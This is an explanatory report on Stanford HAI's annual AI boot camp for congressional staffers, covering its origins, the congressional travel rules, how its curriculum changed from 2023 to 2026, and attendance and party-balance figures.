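# Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI since 2023

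## What is the boot camp, and what was it like before ChatGPT?

The Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a three-day course in artificial intelligence for staffers from the U.S. House of Representatives and Senate. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) teaches it to two dozen or more of them each August on Stanford University's campus in California. HAI held its first boot camp on AI alone in August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

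HAI opened in 2019. It gives research grants to Stanford faculty, publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, and has a policy team that briefs governments. According to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the grants had supported 248 faculty members from all seven Stanford schools, and the institute had dealt with more than 30 federal agencies, congressional offices and foreign governments in one academic year. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy directed HAI at the time, and James Landay, also a computer scientist, directs it now. Its executive director is Russell Wald, who led the policy team in 2022 and helped found Stanford's first boot camp for Congress in 2014.

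### What staffers do, and why a university teaches them

Congressional staff do much of the work that comes before members vote on a bill. In their welcome to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the booklet for that year's participants, Li and Etchemendy described staffers as the people who advise members, develop policy and move legislation forward. Some staffers work in the personal office of one representative or senator, and others work for a committee, which handles bills and oversight in a particular field. According to biographies in the booklet, one aide in a personal office covered technology, defense, foreign affairs, the judiciary and education, while one committee counsel worked only on communications policy. An aide with five subjects has little time to follow the research in any of them, and the top AI conferences alone produce more than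 71,000 papers a year, according to the booklet.

Wald gave further reasons in a 2023 interview for VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*. Wald argued that AI was no longer a subject only for the science and technology committees, because it would affect matters such as health care and labor. Staffers could also learn about AI from Microsoft or Google, Wald said, but companies ultimately want to sell products, while a university can offer professors from many disciplines. The course includes no programming, because Wald wants staffers to understand what the technology can and cannot do and thinks that asking them to build a model would be counterproductive. Wald also refuses to hold the course in Washington, reasoning that people who have flown in are less likely to drop out when a child catches a cold. Other universities have chosen Washington. Bloomberg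 Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a session there at which experts from Johns Hopkins University were to meet about 50 staffers, and similar sessions by Princeton.

HAI also has its own interests in what Congress decides. Its annual report for 2022 lists, under education for policymakers, events to promote a National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power and data for researchers. In the welcome to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Landay, Li and Wald told participants that lasting American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem", which includes Stanford. Wald told VentureBeat that the boot camp does not try to tell people what to do. That may well be true of the individual sessions, but HAI has a stake in research funding.

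### Who may apply

The boot camp is open to mid- and senior-level staffers interested in AI and technology policy, according to the program page, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI*. HAI does not accept congressional fellows, who work on Capitol Hill only temporarily, because it designed the course for permanent staff. Participants must attend in person. HAI pays for a round-trip flight from Washington, lodging near the campus, meals during the program and ground transportation in the Bay Area. Staffers who complete the course receive a Stanford certificate. HAI looks for a mix of party, chamber, race and gender when choosing among applicants, VentureBeat reported. Wald did not want the class to be made up of Senate Intelligence Committee staff.

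### The travel rules

A free trip to California is a gift, and both chambers restrict gifts to their employees. For House staffers the governing texts are House Rule 25 and the House Committee on Ethics' *Travel Regulations* (2021), which took effect that April and remain the version on the House Committee on Ethics website. The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) sets out the procedure:

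1. Stanford, as sponsor, sends an invitation and completes a sponsor form. It must identify any other organization that has given money or help for the trip.
2. The staffer submits that form, a traveler form, the invitation and the attachments to the committee at least 30 days before departure. The committee does not accept requests from sponsors. The employing representative certifies that the trip relates to the staffer's duties; for committee staff, the chair or the senior minority member does so.
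3. The committee reviews the request and must approve it in writing before the trip. If a staffer travels without approval, the office has to pay or ask for approval afterwards. Staffers may not pay for such a trip themselves.
4. Within 15 days of returning, the staffer files a travel disclosure with the House's Legislative Resource Center, which makes it public. The filing includes the approved agenda, any later changes to it, and the lists of people invited and confirmed.

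Senate rules also require approval in advance and a public filing within 30 days afterwards. People outside Stanford can read the boot camp's schedules and guest lists because of these filings.

The rules also affect the content. An agenda must account for each hour and generally include a full day of programming every day, not counting recreation or meals without a substantive session. The committee will not approve travel for professional development, continuing education courses or networking, which the manual classes as personal activities. The manual does recognize educational conferences designed for Congress as official travel. The boot camp therefore has to qualify as a conference on matters within the staffer's job, even though HAI advertises a certificate and the chance to meet other staffers.

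Universities also face looser time limits. A sponsor that employs a registered lobbyist may normally pay for only one calendar day of events. The House exempts public and nonprofit universities, even those that employ lobbyists. The Senate similarly allows one day for an organization with lobbyists and three for a 501(c)(3) charity. A technology company with lobbyists in Washington could not offer staffers the same three days.

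### The 72-hour limit

In the syllabus and notes for the 2023 boot camp, Stanford HAI (2023) told participants that it could not pay for their rides to the airport in Washington because doing so "would start the 72-hour clock", and the program already took up 72 full hours. Stanford HAI did not identify the rule behind this limit in the notes.

The Senate limit of three days for a domestic trip matches the 2023 schedule much better than the general House limit, which is 96 hours within the continental United States, measured from takeoff to landing. The group left Dulles airport at 7:00 on Monday morning and landed back in Washington at 5:19 on Thursday afternoon, a little over 82 hours later. That is almost 14 hours under the House limit, which therefore cannot explain the trip's length. The group spent about 71 hours in California between landing in San Francisco and taking off again, so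 the schedule fits into three days only if the flights do not count.

The remark about taxis is harder to explain. The concern may come from House regulations, which define the date of departure as the day the sponsor begins paying. But Stanford also paid for the flight, so under that definition the time limit would have started at takeoff and expired before the group got home. A ride to the airport early on the same Monday would not have changed the date. HAI may simply have been cautious.

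In practice, the Senate rule caps the boot camp at about its present length, because one program serves both chambers. House staffers could stay perhaps half a day longer. HAI does not have to use all the time available, but Stanford has run its boot camps for Congress over three days since the beginning.

### Three founding dates

Stanford's accounts give 2014, 2019 and 2022 as the start of the boot camp, and each date refers to a real event.

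The 2014 boot camp was about cybersecurity. Amy Zegart and Herbert Lin organized it for two dozen senior staffers (Hoover Institution, 2014). Hoover, a policy research center at Stanford, co-sponsored it with the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The aim was to give staffers knowledge and contacts that would help them write better laws, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*. They heard from technology executives, visited Google and acted out a cyber crisis as government officials and company staff. Wald recalled someone on the Intelligence Committee saying that taking them from a three to a five out of ten on the subject would be a service to the nation.

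A second cyber boot camp followed in August 2015, with thirty staffers expected, according to CISAC's *Congressional Staffers Headed to Stanford for Cybersecurity Training*. A third in 2017 drew almost three dozen and had a waiting list, according to CISAC's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*.

The boot camp added AI to its title in August 2019, when HAI joined Hoover and the new Stanford Cyber Policy Center in sponsoring a Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp. *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, 2019) suggests that much of the program was still about security. Staffers tried to break into webcams in a hacking lab and decided whether a fictional hospital should pay a ransom to recover its data. The AI part included a session on machine learning and its biases, a talk by Li on sensors in hospitals, and a keynote dinner on how to govern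 AI. Although the boot camp existed before HAI joined, Stanford HAI (2023) stated that it had launched the program in 2019 with 24 attendees.

A year earlier HAI had used a different starting point. In Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), it called the August 2022 event "inaugural" and the first Stanford boot camp for Congress on AI alone. The position of each later edition depends on which of the three dates one uses:

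| Year | Counting all Stanford boot camps for Congress since 2014 | Counting from 2019 | Counting from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1st | | |
| 2015 | 2nd | | |
| 2017 | 3rd | | |
| 2019 | 4th | 1st | |
| 2022 | 5th | 2nd | 1st |
| 2023 | 6th | 3rd | 2nd |
| 2024 | 7th | 4th | 3rd |
| 2025 | 8th | 5th | 4th |
| 2026 | 9th | 6th | 5th |

The 2023 boot camp is the second edition and the 2026 one the fifth only if the count starts in 2022. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) counts this way, calling the 2024 edition the third. HAI's program page, which announces the 2026 dates, describes the boot camp as "now in its fifth year", which also fits a count from 2022. However, the phrase introduces an undated video, and it would also have been correct in 2025 if the count started in 2019.

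### The 2022 edition

The cover of the 2022 booklet gives the dates as August 8–11, but all the sessions took place on the first three days. The sources disagree slightly about attendance. HAI's article that week gives 25 staffers, while the booklet contains 26 biographies and the annual report also gives 26. LegiStorm counted 24 in the travel disclosures, 13 working for Democrats and 11 for Republicans. HAI later gave a total of 76 participants for the 2019, 2022 and 2023 boot camps, and subtracting 24 for 2019 and 28 for 2023 also leaves 24. That is probably the number who traveled, since LegiStorm's count is based on filings made after the trip. HAI described the group as the largest delegation to have come to campus, which is hard to reconcile with the almost three dozen at the 2017 cyber boot camp.

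Of the 26 people in the booklet, 13 came from personal offices, 12 from committees and one from the Congressional Black Caucus. The committees included Intelligence, Judiciary and Financial Services in the House, and Commerce and Foreign Relations in the Senate.

The agenda has 16 numbered sessions, one of them a laboratory visit:

- **Monday:** the basic concepts of AI; safe and robust systems; data; automation and work; foundation models.
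- **Tuesday:** international security and intelligence; disinformation and deepfakes; competition with China; climate; the view from industry.
- **Wednesday:** education; arts and culture; health care; AI in government; addiction to digital products; a visit to the Virtual Human Interaction Lab to try virtual reality.

On the first evening, Li and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, held a public-style conversation on new developments. The second evening's keynote dinner was about democracy and disinformation, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice was among the speakers. Unlike the cyber boot camps of 2014, 2017 and 2019, the program had no role-playing exercise.

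Most of the teaching covered how AI affects some part of society and what government might do about it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told staffers that for every dollar companies spend on technology, they need to spend another nine or ten on reorganization and training, which helps explain why AI had not yet raised productivity. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, suggested society-wide limits on data collection. The law professor Daniel Ho pointed out that fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs went into government, and described an iris scanner that US Customs and Border Protection abandoned after the contractor refused to explain its flaws.

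The boot camp already covered foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, is one example. Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, of HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models, had an hour on Monday afternoon to explain how developers build these models, what that requires and what the consequences might be. Liang warned that competition was leading the big technology companies to keep the most capable models private and stop releasing their datasets. He compared the models to infrastructure and argued that a society should not leave all its roads in private hands.

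Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, also came up under other headings. The session on deepfakes covered generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one neural network makes fakes and another tries to detect them. The description of the conversation between Li and Manyika mentions models that create realistic images from scratch. But the 2022 agenda had no separate session on how governments should regulate foundation models.

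## What was taught in each edition, and how did the format change?

Each edition from 2023 to 2026 started late on a Monday morning in August, after the group's flight from Washington had landed, and finished on Wednesday evening. Most sessions are one-hour panels in which two or three speakers, usually Stanford faculty, talk with a moderator. HAI staff go over the main concepts at breakfast, and most days end with a fireside chat or a keynote dinner. The travel rules have kept the program at three days, so HAI has had to shorten breaks or drop subjects to make room for new ones.

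The agendas and syllabuses show what HAI planned. HAI numbered site visits and fireside chats as sessions in some years but not others, so a fair comparison has to leave them out.

### 2023: foundation models and a crisis over Taiwan

The 2023 edition, on August 7–9, was the first after the release of ChatGPT. It had 13 numbered sessions, down from 15 in 2022. Three were about generative AI and together took two and three-quarter hours, about a fifth of the time for numbered sessions.

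On Monday afternoon, Percy Liang had 45 minutes to cover the basics of foundation models. The plan was much the same as in 2022, but Stanford HAI (2023) now used ChatGPT as the example of such a model in the syllabus.

The next session was an hour on the governance of foundation models, which had no session of its own in 2022. Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Zhang, who managed HAI's policy initiatives, covered the regulations, guidelines and best practices that governments were considering. The session description lists transparency, accountability and inclusivity as key considerations.

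The session on deepfakes came on Wednesday morning. In its description, HAI blamed generative AI for fake images and videos that people cannot distinguish from real ones, and warned that consumers were becoming less sure what to believe. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Michael Tomz, a political scientist, were to discuss how policy could protect people from fake content. Disinformation came up again that evening at a keynote dinner on democracy, along with authoritarian governments' use of AI to watch and control their populations.

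Straight after the deepfakes session, staffers spent three hours in a crisis simulation. They played the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on foreign and military policy, during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait that involved the possible use of AI for national security purposes. The exercise had four parts:

1. a briefing and a first phase, together lasting 90 minutes
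2. a working lunch of half an hour
3. an "outbrief", in which participants normally report their decisions
4. a second phase, which shared another 90 minutes with the outbrief.

Three scholars from Stanford's security and international studies centers ran the simulation. Four master's students were facilitators, which suggests that the staffers worked in small groups. The syllabus has no other details about the scenario, so it is unclear what kind of AI system it involved or what the staffers had to decide.

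The session on China came right after the simulation, and its panel included Oriana Mastro, one of the scholars who had run the simulation. Stanford HAI stated in the session description that China intended to lead in AI for economic, political and military advantage and that the Communist Party used AI to commit human rights abuses. Stanford HAI assumed that the United States should stay ahead, and the panel was to consider how the country could keep its technological lead and its "human-centered values".

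Tuesday's sessions covered climate, addiction, education, health care and government. The climate session was about how AI could help reach net-zero emissions and prepare for extreme weather, and how much carbon dioxide AI's own computing causes. The addiction session was less about AI than any other. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who runs a Stanford addiction clinic, was to explain how easy access to rewarding things, from drugs and food to games and social media, makes people vulnerable to compulsive use. The connection to AI was that platforms use it to make their products more potent.

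### 2024: chips, spies and a visit to the robots

There are two versions of the program for August 5–7, 2024. A draft syllabus attached to a copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* has 15 sessions. The final agenda has 14 and is posted on HAI's website in three parts, beginning with Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Bootcamp* (2024) for the first day. The final syllabus attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) labels the first evening's fireside chat "Session 6", and counting that chat would make 15. The session titles that LegiStorm (2024) took from travel disclosures match the final agenda.

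The main cut between the draft and the final version was the session on addiction. The draft lists Lembke as "invited", so she may not have been available. Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Boot Camp* (2024), the agenda for the second day, lists a session at the same hour on automation and the future of work, which had been the subject of a keynote dinner in 2023.

HAI added an hour-long session on computing power and chips. In 2023, computing power had come up only as a basic concept in the opening survey and as a source of emissions in the climate session. The new session covered high-performance chips, the trade-off between computing and energy use, and the importance of computing power for national competitiveness. Kunle Olukotun and Azalia Mirhoseini, who both work on computer systems, were the speakers.

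A session on international security and American intelligence agencies, a subject returning from the 2022 program, replaced the one on China. In the draft, HAI had called the session "National Security" and written that poor education about intelligence was "fueling conspiracy theories". The final description mentions misinformation and policy missteps instead. Panelists were to separate fact from fiction about spying and explain why AI was an "adapt-or-fail moment" for the agencies. The crisis simulation remained, with the same Taiwan Strait scenario and three-hour length.

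Liang's introduction to foundation models remained a 45-minute session on Monday. HAI moved the panel on governing these models to the end of Wednesday and changed its topics from transparency, accountability and inclusivity in the draft agenda to transparency, copyrights and privacy in the final one. By then, copyright and personal data had become practical questions for anyone writing a bill about these models. A law professor and a privacy researcher joined Bommasani on the panel.

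The draft description of the deepfakes session attributes deepfakes to generative AI, as in 2023, but the final version attributes them to generative adversarial networks, the older technique that the 2022 session had covered. HAI may have copied an old description.

On Wednesday afternoon the group visited the Stanford Robotics Center for an hour. Staffers were to learn about the history of automation, watch demonstrations and hear about uses of robots in fields such as health care. It was the first site visit on the program since one to the virtual reality laboratory in 2022.

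### 2025: more subjects and no simulation

The 2025 edition, on August 11–13, had the fullest program of the four. Its final syllabus, attached to a copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), lists 17 numbered sessions, one of which is another visit to the Robotics Center. The other 16 came to 15.5 hours, compared with 13.75 the year before.

HAI found the time by dropping the three-hour simulation and keeping the group on campus through Tuesday afternoon. In 2023 and 2024, Tuesday's schedule had a gap of about two and a half hours between the afternoon sessions and the evening program, long enough for a trip back to the hotel.

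Five sessions had new titles and largely new content:

- **Human-centered AI.** James Landay opened the program with half an hour on HAI's own approach to design, which involves users, affected communities and experts from outside computer science early in a project.
- **AI agents.** These are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. HAI's examples were travel bookings and prescription refills, and the concerns it listed were lost jobs, security weaknesses and handing over control.
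- **Robotics.** Three engineers discussed what happens when developers combine AI with machines that move through the physical world, including autonomous vehicles.
- **Scientific discovery.** This covered the use of AI to predict protein structures, model the climate and find new materials.
- **Energy.** The session replaced the one on climate. HAI kept the passage about AI's demand for power and its environmental impact but removed the half about using AI against climate change. The new questions were whether AI research could use power more efficiently and whether better storage and transmission would help.

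The 2025 energy session covered much of the same subject as the 2023 teaching on climate, but for a different purpose. In 2023, staffers would have heard about AI as a possible tool for cutting emissions, while the 2025 session was about supplying the electricity that AI needs. Ram Rajagopal, an engineer who spoke about climate in 2023, was also on the 2025 panel.

Before the session on science, the group spent an hour at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, a federal laboratory that Stanford operates. Staffers were to see several facilities where researchers develop materials and methods for physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. All three speakers in the science session worked at SLAC. The visit also gave HAI a chance to show staffers the kind of publicly funded research it wants Congress to support.

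HAI devoted less of the program solely to generative AI, dropping Liang's introduction to foundation models and widening the governance session to AI in general. The governance session's new description mentions laws that put "guardrails" around the development of models and institutes that help governments evaluate AI. The deepfakes session became one on tools for identifying AI-made content, including digital signatures, disclosure standards and provenance systems, which record where a piece of content came from. According to HAI, policymakers had moved from asking what was possible to asking what could be done. Judging by its description, the new session was more useful to someone drafting legislation than a general warning about fakes.

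The topic of the keynote dinners also changed, from AI and democracy in 2023 and 2024 to open innovation and global competition in 2025. Democratic values were still discussed in 2025, but as one of several concerns to balance.

#### What happened to the simulation

HAI still advertised the three-hour simulation in the course description at the top of the final 2025 syllabus, but the agenda doesn't include it. The outdated description came from the 2023 syllabus, and Stanford HAI (2024) had also used it on its event page.

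Another office's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* includes the invitation letter, which HAI sent on July 3, 2025. In the letter, HAI repeated most of the paragraph about the program's contents but replaced the sentence on the simulation with one about visits to "important sites on the Stanford campus". HAI had therefore planned the visits more than five weeks before the event, and probably forgot to correct the syllabus. It gave no reason for the change in either document.

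With this change, staffers lost their only long exercise. A laboratory visit can include demonstrations, but it does not require a group to make decisions under pressure with incomplete information. The security session grew from an hour to 90 minutes in 2025 and got a new title about strategic competition. Its description hardly changed from 2024 and is still mostly about espionage. No session description from 2025 or 2026 mentions China or Taiwan.

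### 2026: no introductory survey

The 2026 edition took place on August 10–12. HAI printed the booklet before the event. Its agenda and session descriptions list the same 15 numbered sessions, though the times sometimes differ by 15 minutes. The sessions total 15 and a half hours, the same as in 2025.

The 2026 edition dropped the survey of basic concepts. In the three previous editions, Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and education fellow at HAI, had explained neural networks, computing power, the difference between narrow and general AI, and gradient descent, the method by which a model improves through many small corrections. His survey lasted an hour in 2023 and 2024 and 45 minutes in 2025. In 2026, Landay's session on human-centered AI filled the opening hour. The booklet does not explain the change, but HAI may have judged that staffers now arrive knowing the basics. Staffers without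 that background now started the technical material with the session on data.

The new session, "Updating the Law in the Age of AI", had almost the same Wednesday afternoon slot as the 2025 session on identifying AI-made content, which Stanford HAI dropped. HAI described the problem as making pre-internet legal frameworks relevant to AI. The panel included Pfefferkorn, who had spoken about synthetic media in 2023 and 2025, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor who studies democracy and the governance of technology. HAI's description does not mention deepfakes, though Pfefferkorn may well have talked about them.

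In 2026, HAI no longer treated generative AI as a separate subject but still taught some of its uses and consequences. No session title contained the words "foundation model", "deepfake" or "synthetic media", and the session descriptions did not use the term "generative AI". The session on agents, which HAI moved from the first day to the end of the third, covered systems that generally run on large language models.

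Both site visits remained, at slightly different times. Staffers visited the Robotics Center just before the session on robotics and began Wednesday with breakfast and a tour at SLAC. The science panel, previously made up of SLAC researchers, now had an expert in operations research and a physician who uses computing to study how drugs work. The keynote dinner moved further toward industrial policy, with a talk on how to build an "AI stack" (the layers of technology from chips to applications) that is designed and assembled in the United States.

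### The four editions compared

The table counts numbered sessions and leaves out site visits, evening talks and the simulation. Changes are from the previous year, so 2023 is compared with 2022.

| Edition | Dates | Numbered sessions | Site visits | Crisis simulation | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | August 7–9 | 13 | None | Yes, 3 hours | Governance of foundation models | Security and intelligence; arts and culture; future of work (moved to a dinner) |
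| 2024 | August 5–7 | 14 | Robotics Center | Yes, 3 hours | Computing power and chips; security and intelligence; future of work | China; addiction |
| 2025 | August 11–13 | 16 | Robotics Center; SLAC | No | Human-centered AI; agents; robotics; scientific discovery; energy | Basics of foundation models; climate; future of work (moved to a dinner) |
| 2026 | August 10–12 | 15 | Robotics Center; SLAC | No | Updating the law | Introductory survey; identifying AI-made content |

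Six sessions kept the same title in all four editions: data, safe and robust AI, health care, education, AI in government, and the role of business. The governance session also continued, and its scope widened in 2025. Seven of the 13 sessions from 2023 were still taught in 2026, often with nearly the same description.

The program's hours grew less than its number of sessions. Including the simulation and site visits, the daytime program lasted 15 and three-quarter hours in 2023, 17 and three-quarters in 2024, about 17 and a quarter in 2025, and nearly 17 and a half in 2026. The largest increase came in 2024, when there was only one more numbered session than in 2023. In 2025 HAI mainly replaced one long exercise with several shorter sessions.

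### How much of the program was about AI risk?

Every edition included a one-hour session called "Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe & Robust AI". Its description stayed the same from 2023 to 2025, and HAI made only minor wording changes in 2026. The session covers systems whose mistakes can be dangerous, such as driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft. Developers of these systems have to deal with biased inputs, changing conditions, and models whose decisions are hard to explain. They also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much efficiency to give up for safety, which HAI called "often politically fraught".

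This is mainly the approach of safety engineering. Mykel Kochenderfer, who was on the panel every year, designs decision-making systems for aircraft, and his early work led to a program for preventing midair collisions. The second speaker varied. Sanmi Koyejo, who appeared in 2024 and 2026, studies trustworthy machine learning and its use in health care and neuroscience.

Other sessions also dealt with risk. Those on data covered bias and privacy, those on deepfakes covered deception, and those on agents covered security weaknesses and the delegation of control. The governance panels in 2025 and 2026 included Rob Reich, a political theorist who had advised the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in 2024–25. The 2026 panel also included Deborah Raji, who works on evaluating AI systems and holding their developers accountable.

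None of the session descriptions from 2023 to 2026 mentions using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems. The closest is the phrase "delegation of control" in the description of the session on agents, which gives everyday errands as examples. Staffers could not have told from the program which sessions, if any, would discuss catastrophic risks.

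The talks may have changed much more than their descriptions. Kochenderfer could have spent his hour in 2026 on language models, and Andy Zhang, who moderated the session on agents, studies how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders have little way to check, because HAI did not record the discussions in 2023 and held most of them under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

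## Who attended, and did the cohorts grow?

More staffers applied to the boot camp after ChatGPT appeared, but HAI added only a few places, and the increase did not last. HAI expected 24 staffers in 2026, probably the same number that traveled in 2022.

### Applications and places

Stanford HAI reported receiving 40% more applications in 2023 than the year before and cited this as a sign that the program had grown. Daniel Zhang said that interest had risen because AI was moving "from fringe technology to mainstream". Wald said in the Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp* that HAI had responded by increasing the number of places from 24 to 28, while trying to maintain the quality of the training. Places rose by about 17%, so there were about 20% more applicants for each place.

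HAI gave only the percentage, but hundreds of people applied for the 28 places, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *uae taps new help to gin up good press* (2023), a news roundup reposted on a blog. If "hundreds" means at least 200, at most about one in seven applicants got in. On the same assumption, HAI received at least 140 applications in 2022, or about six for each place. The boot camp was probably already turning away most applicants before ChatGPT was released, so the number of attendees was never a good measure of interest.

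ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the increase in applications, but it may also have helped that more people on Capitol Hill had heard of the boot camp by 2023, after the 2022 edition, the first on AI alone. The 40% figure covers a single year, and HAI did not include application numbers in the 2026 booklet, so it is unclear whether demand kept rising.

### Attendance

The published counts measure different things. Some are lists of people HAI expected, and others come from documents that staffers filed after the trip.

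| Edition | Count | Source | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | LegiStorm | Travel disclosures |
| 2023 | 28 | Stanford HAI | Organizer's figure, published after the event |
| 2023 | 32 | LegiStorm | Participation lists in travel disclosures |
| 2024 | 27 | LegiStorm | Participation lists in travel disclosures |
| 2024 | 16, House only | U.S. House of Representatives | Final participant list, dated a week after the event |
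| 2025 | 19, House only | U.S. House of Representatives | Invitation list |
| 2025 | At least 10, House only | U.S. House of Representatives | Expense forms completed after the event |
| 2026 | 24 | Stanford HAI | Biographies printed before the event |

LegiStorm, a company that compiles data on congressional staff, described participation from 2022 to 2024 as steady, which seems right. The cohort was largest in 2023 by either count, and had shrunk by 2026 if that year's booklet matches who attended. The number who traveled in 2026 may differ by a few, since the 2022 booklet had two more biographies than the number of travelers LegiStorm counted.

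### The two figures for 2023

HAI's and LegiStorm's figures for 2023 differ by four, and both are open to doubt. HAI published its figure of 28 after the event, but Wald had given the Washington Examiner the same number the week before, so HAI may have repeated the number of places. LegiStorm used the participation lists that staffers attach to their disclosures, and HAI revises these lists as people drop out.

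The 2024 lists show how combining early and final lists can inflate a count. One filing published by the U.S. House of Representatives contains both an early list of 15 House participants and the final list of 16. Three people dropped out and four joined between the two lists, so together they have 19 different names, three more than the final list. If LegiStorm combined early and late lists from both chambers in 2023, four dropouts would be enough to raise the count from 28 to 32.

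This is the most likely explanation, and if it is correct, 28 is the better figure for 2023. LegiStorm's 2022 count does not have the same problem, because the site's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists 24 separate trips.

Alternatively, LegiStorm may have included people who were visiting Stanford for something else. CNS Maryland's *Congressional Travel Explorer*, a database of congressional trips, lists a five-day trip paid for by Stanford that ended on August 11, 2023, a day after the boot camp group flew home. It lists another that began on August 6, a day before the group left Washington. Both travelers probably attended the boot camp, though, because staffers sometimes add a day at their own expense. The House Committee on Ethics approved an extra day for one boot camp participant in 2024, and for another in 2025, as a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives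 shows.

### The missing total for 2025

The House records give only a range for the size of the House part of the 2025 cohort. An early House list has 15 names. HAI then added four people from the offices of Representatives Michael Rulli, Lauren Underwood, Sarah McBride and Gary Palmer, bringing the invitation list to 19.

At least ten of the 19 invitees traveled. Eight of them share one expense form, which the U.S. House of Representatives published with the filings from the offices of McBride and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries. This form doesn't list every House traveler, because its instructions allow a sponsor to list several people together only if all their information is identical. The travelers from Palmer's office and the House Science Committee had different airfares, so HAI filled in a separate form for each. Some of the other nine invitees may also have had their own forms.

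Some of the 19 may not have gone. The same aide to Underwood is on the 2025 invitation list and in the 2026 booklet, and HAI is unlikely to have given one person a place two years in a row when so many others were applying.

The number of Senate staff who attended in 2025 is unknown. If 10 or 11 attended, as seems to have happened in 2024 and 2026, the whole cohort had between 20 and 30 members. That range is consistent with a steady size but too wide to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

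### Chambers, parties and kinds of office

There is no complete list of offices for 2023, so the next table covers the lists that exist for later years. It gives a party for staff of personal offices, leadership offices and party groups, but not for committee staff, because both parties employ people on most committees and the lists do not show which party each person works for.

| List | Total | Personal offices | Committees | Leadership offices and member groups | Republican | Democratic | Party not given |
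|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, House final list | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025, House invitation list | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 2026, House biographies | 14 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2026, Senate biographies | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

House staffers were the majority in 2024 and 2026. Subtracting the 16 House names from LegiStorm's total of 27 leaves 11 Senate staffers in 2024, though that count is too high if LegiStorm also combined early and late lists that year. Senate offices were still more likely than House offices to have someone at the boot camp. In 2026, the cohort included staff from eight of the 100 senators' offices and 11 of the 435 representatives' offices.

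Staffers were split almost evenly between the parties every year. LegiStorm counted 16 working for Republicans and 15 for Democrats in 2023, and 13 for each party in 2024. In each of those years, one other person wasn't counted under either party. LegiStorm's page on the 2022 trip groups travelers by the party of the member who approved the travel, so it can include committee staff.

LegiStorm took these numbers as evidence that Republican and Democratic interest had remained similar, but the evidence is weak because HAI deliberately chooses a mix of parties. HAI could have admitted equal numbers even if twice as many Democrats as Republicans had applied. Only a breakdown of applications by party would show whether one party was more interested.

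The largest change is in the kind of office attendees worked for. In the 2022 booklet, 12 of the 26 people worked for committees. In 2026, only three of the 24 did, one each for the House and Senate appropriations committees, which write spending bills, and one for the House select committee on China. Two others in 2026 worked for the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee, which advises Republican senators. They are not counted as committee staff here because neither group handles legislation.

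The trend may not have been smooth. Five of the 19 House invitees in 2025 were committee staff, three of them from the Science Committee. In 2024, three people dropped off the House list late, including one staffer from the Financial Services Committee and one from the China committee.

Committee staff prepare hearings and negotiate the text of bills in their field. A cohort from 19 personal offices spreads knowledge of AI more widely but includes fewer people who can rewrite a bill in committee. HAI may have chosen this mix, or more personal offices may have applied as AI became relevant to every member of Congress.

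House participants also seem to have become less senior, at least by title. Three of the 16 on the 2024 list were legislative assistants, who handle particular subjects and usually rank below an office's legislative director. In 2025, nine of the 19 invitees were legislative assistants or aides, and in 2026 seven of the 14 were legislative assistants. Titles vary between offices, though, and a legislative assistant who covers AI may be more useful to HAI than a chief of staff who does not.

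### Offices that already led on AI

The 2023 boot camp attracted at least one office already prominent in AI policy, Representative Ted Lieu's. That year's list also included aides to Senators Bernie Sanders and Rick Scott and staff from several committees. One disclosure came from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), and Stanford HAI quoted a counsel to the House Judiciary Committee. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi approved another trip that year, according to a House filing.

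Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and the senators working with him on AI sent no one from their offices to the 2023 boot camp, the Washington Examiner reported. They were leading the Senate's main effort on AI and preparing a framework for legislation. They may have felt less need for the boot camp because they were also organizing their own forums with experts to educate senators.

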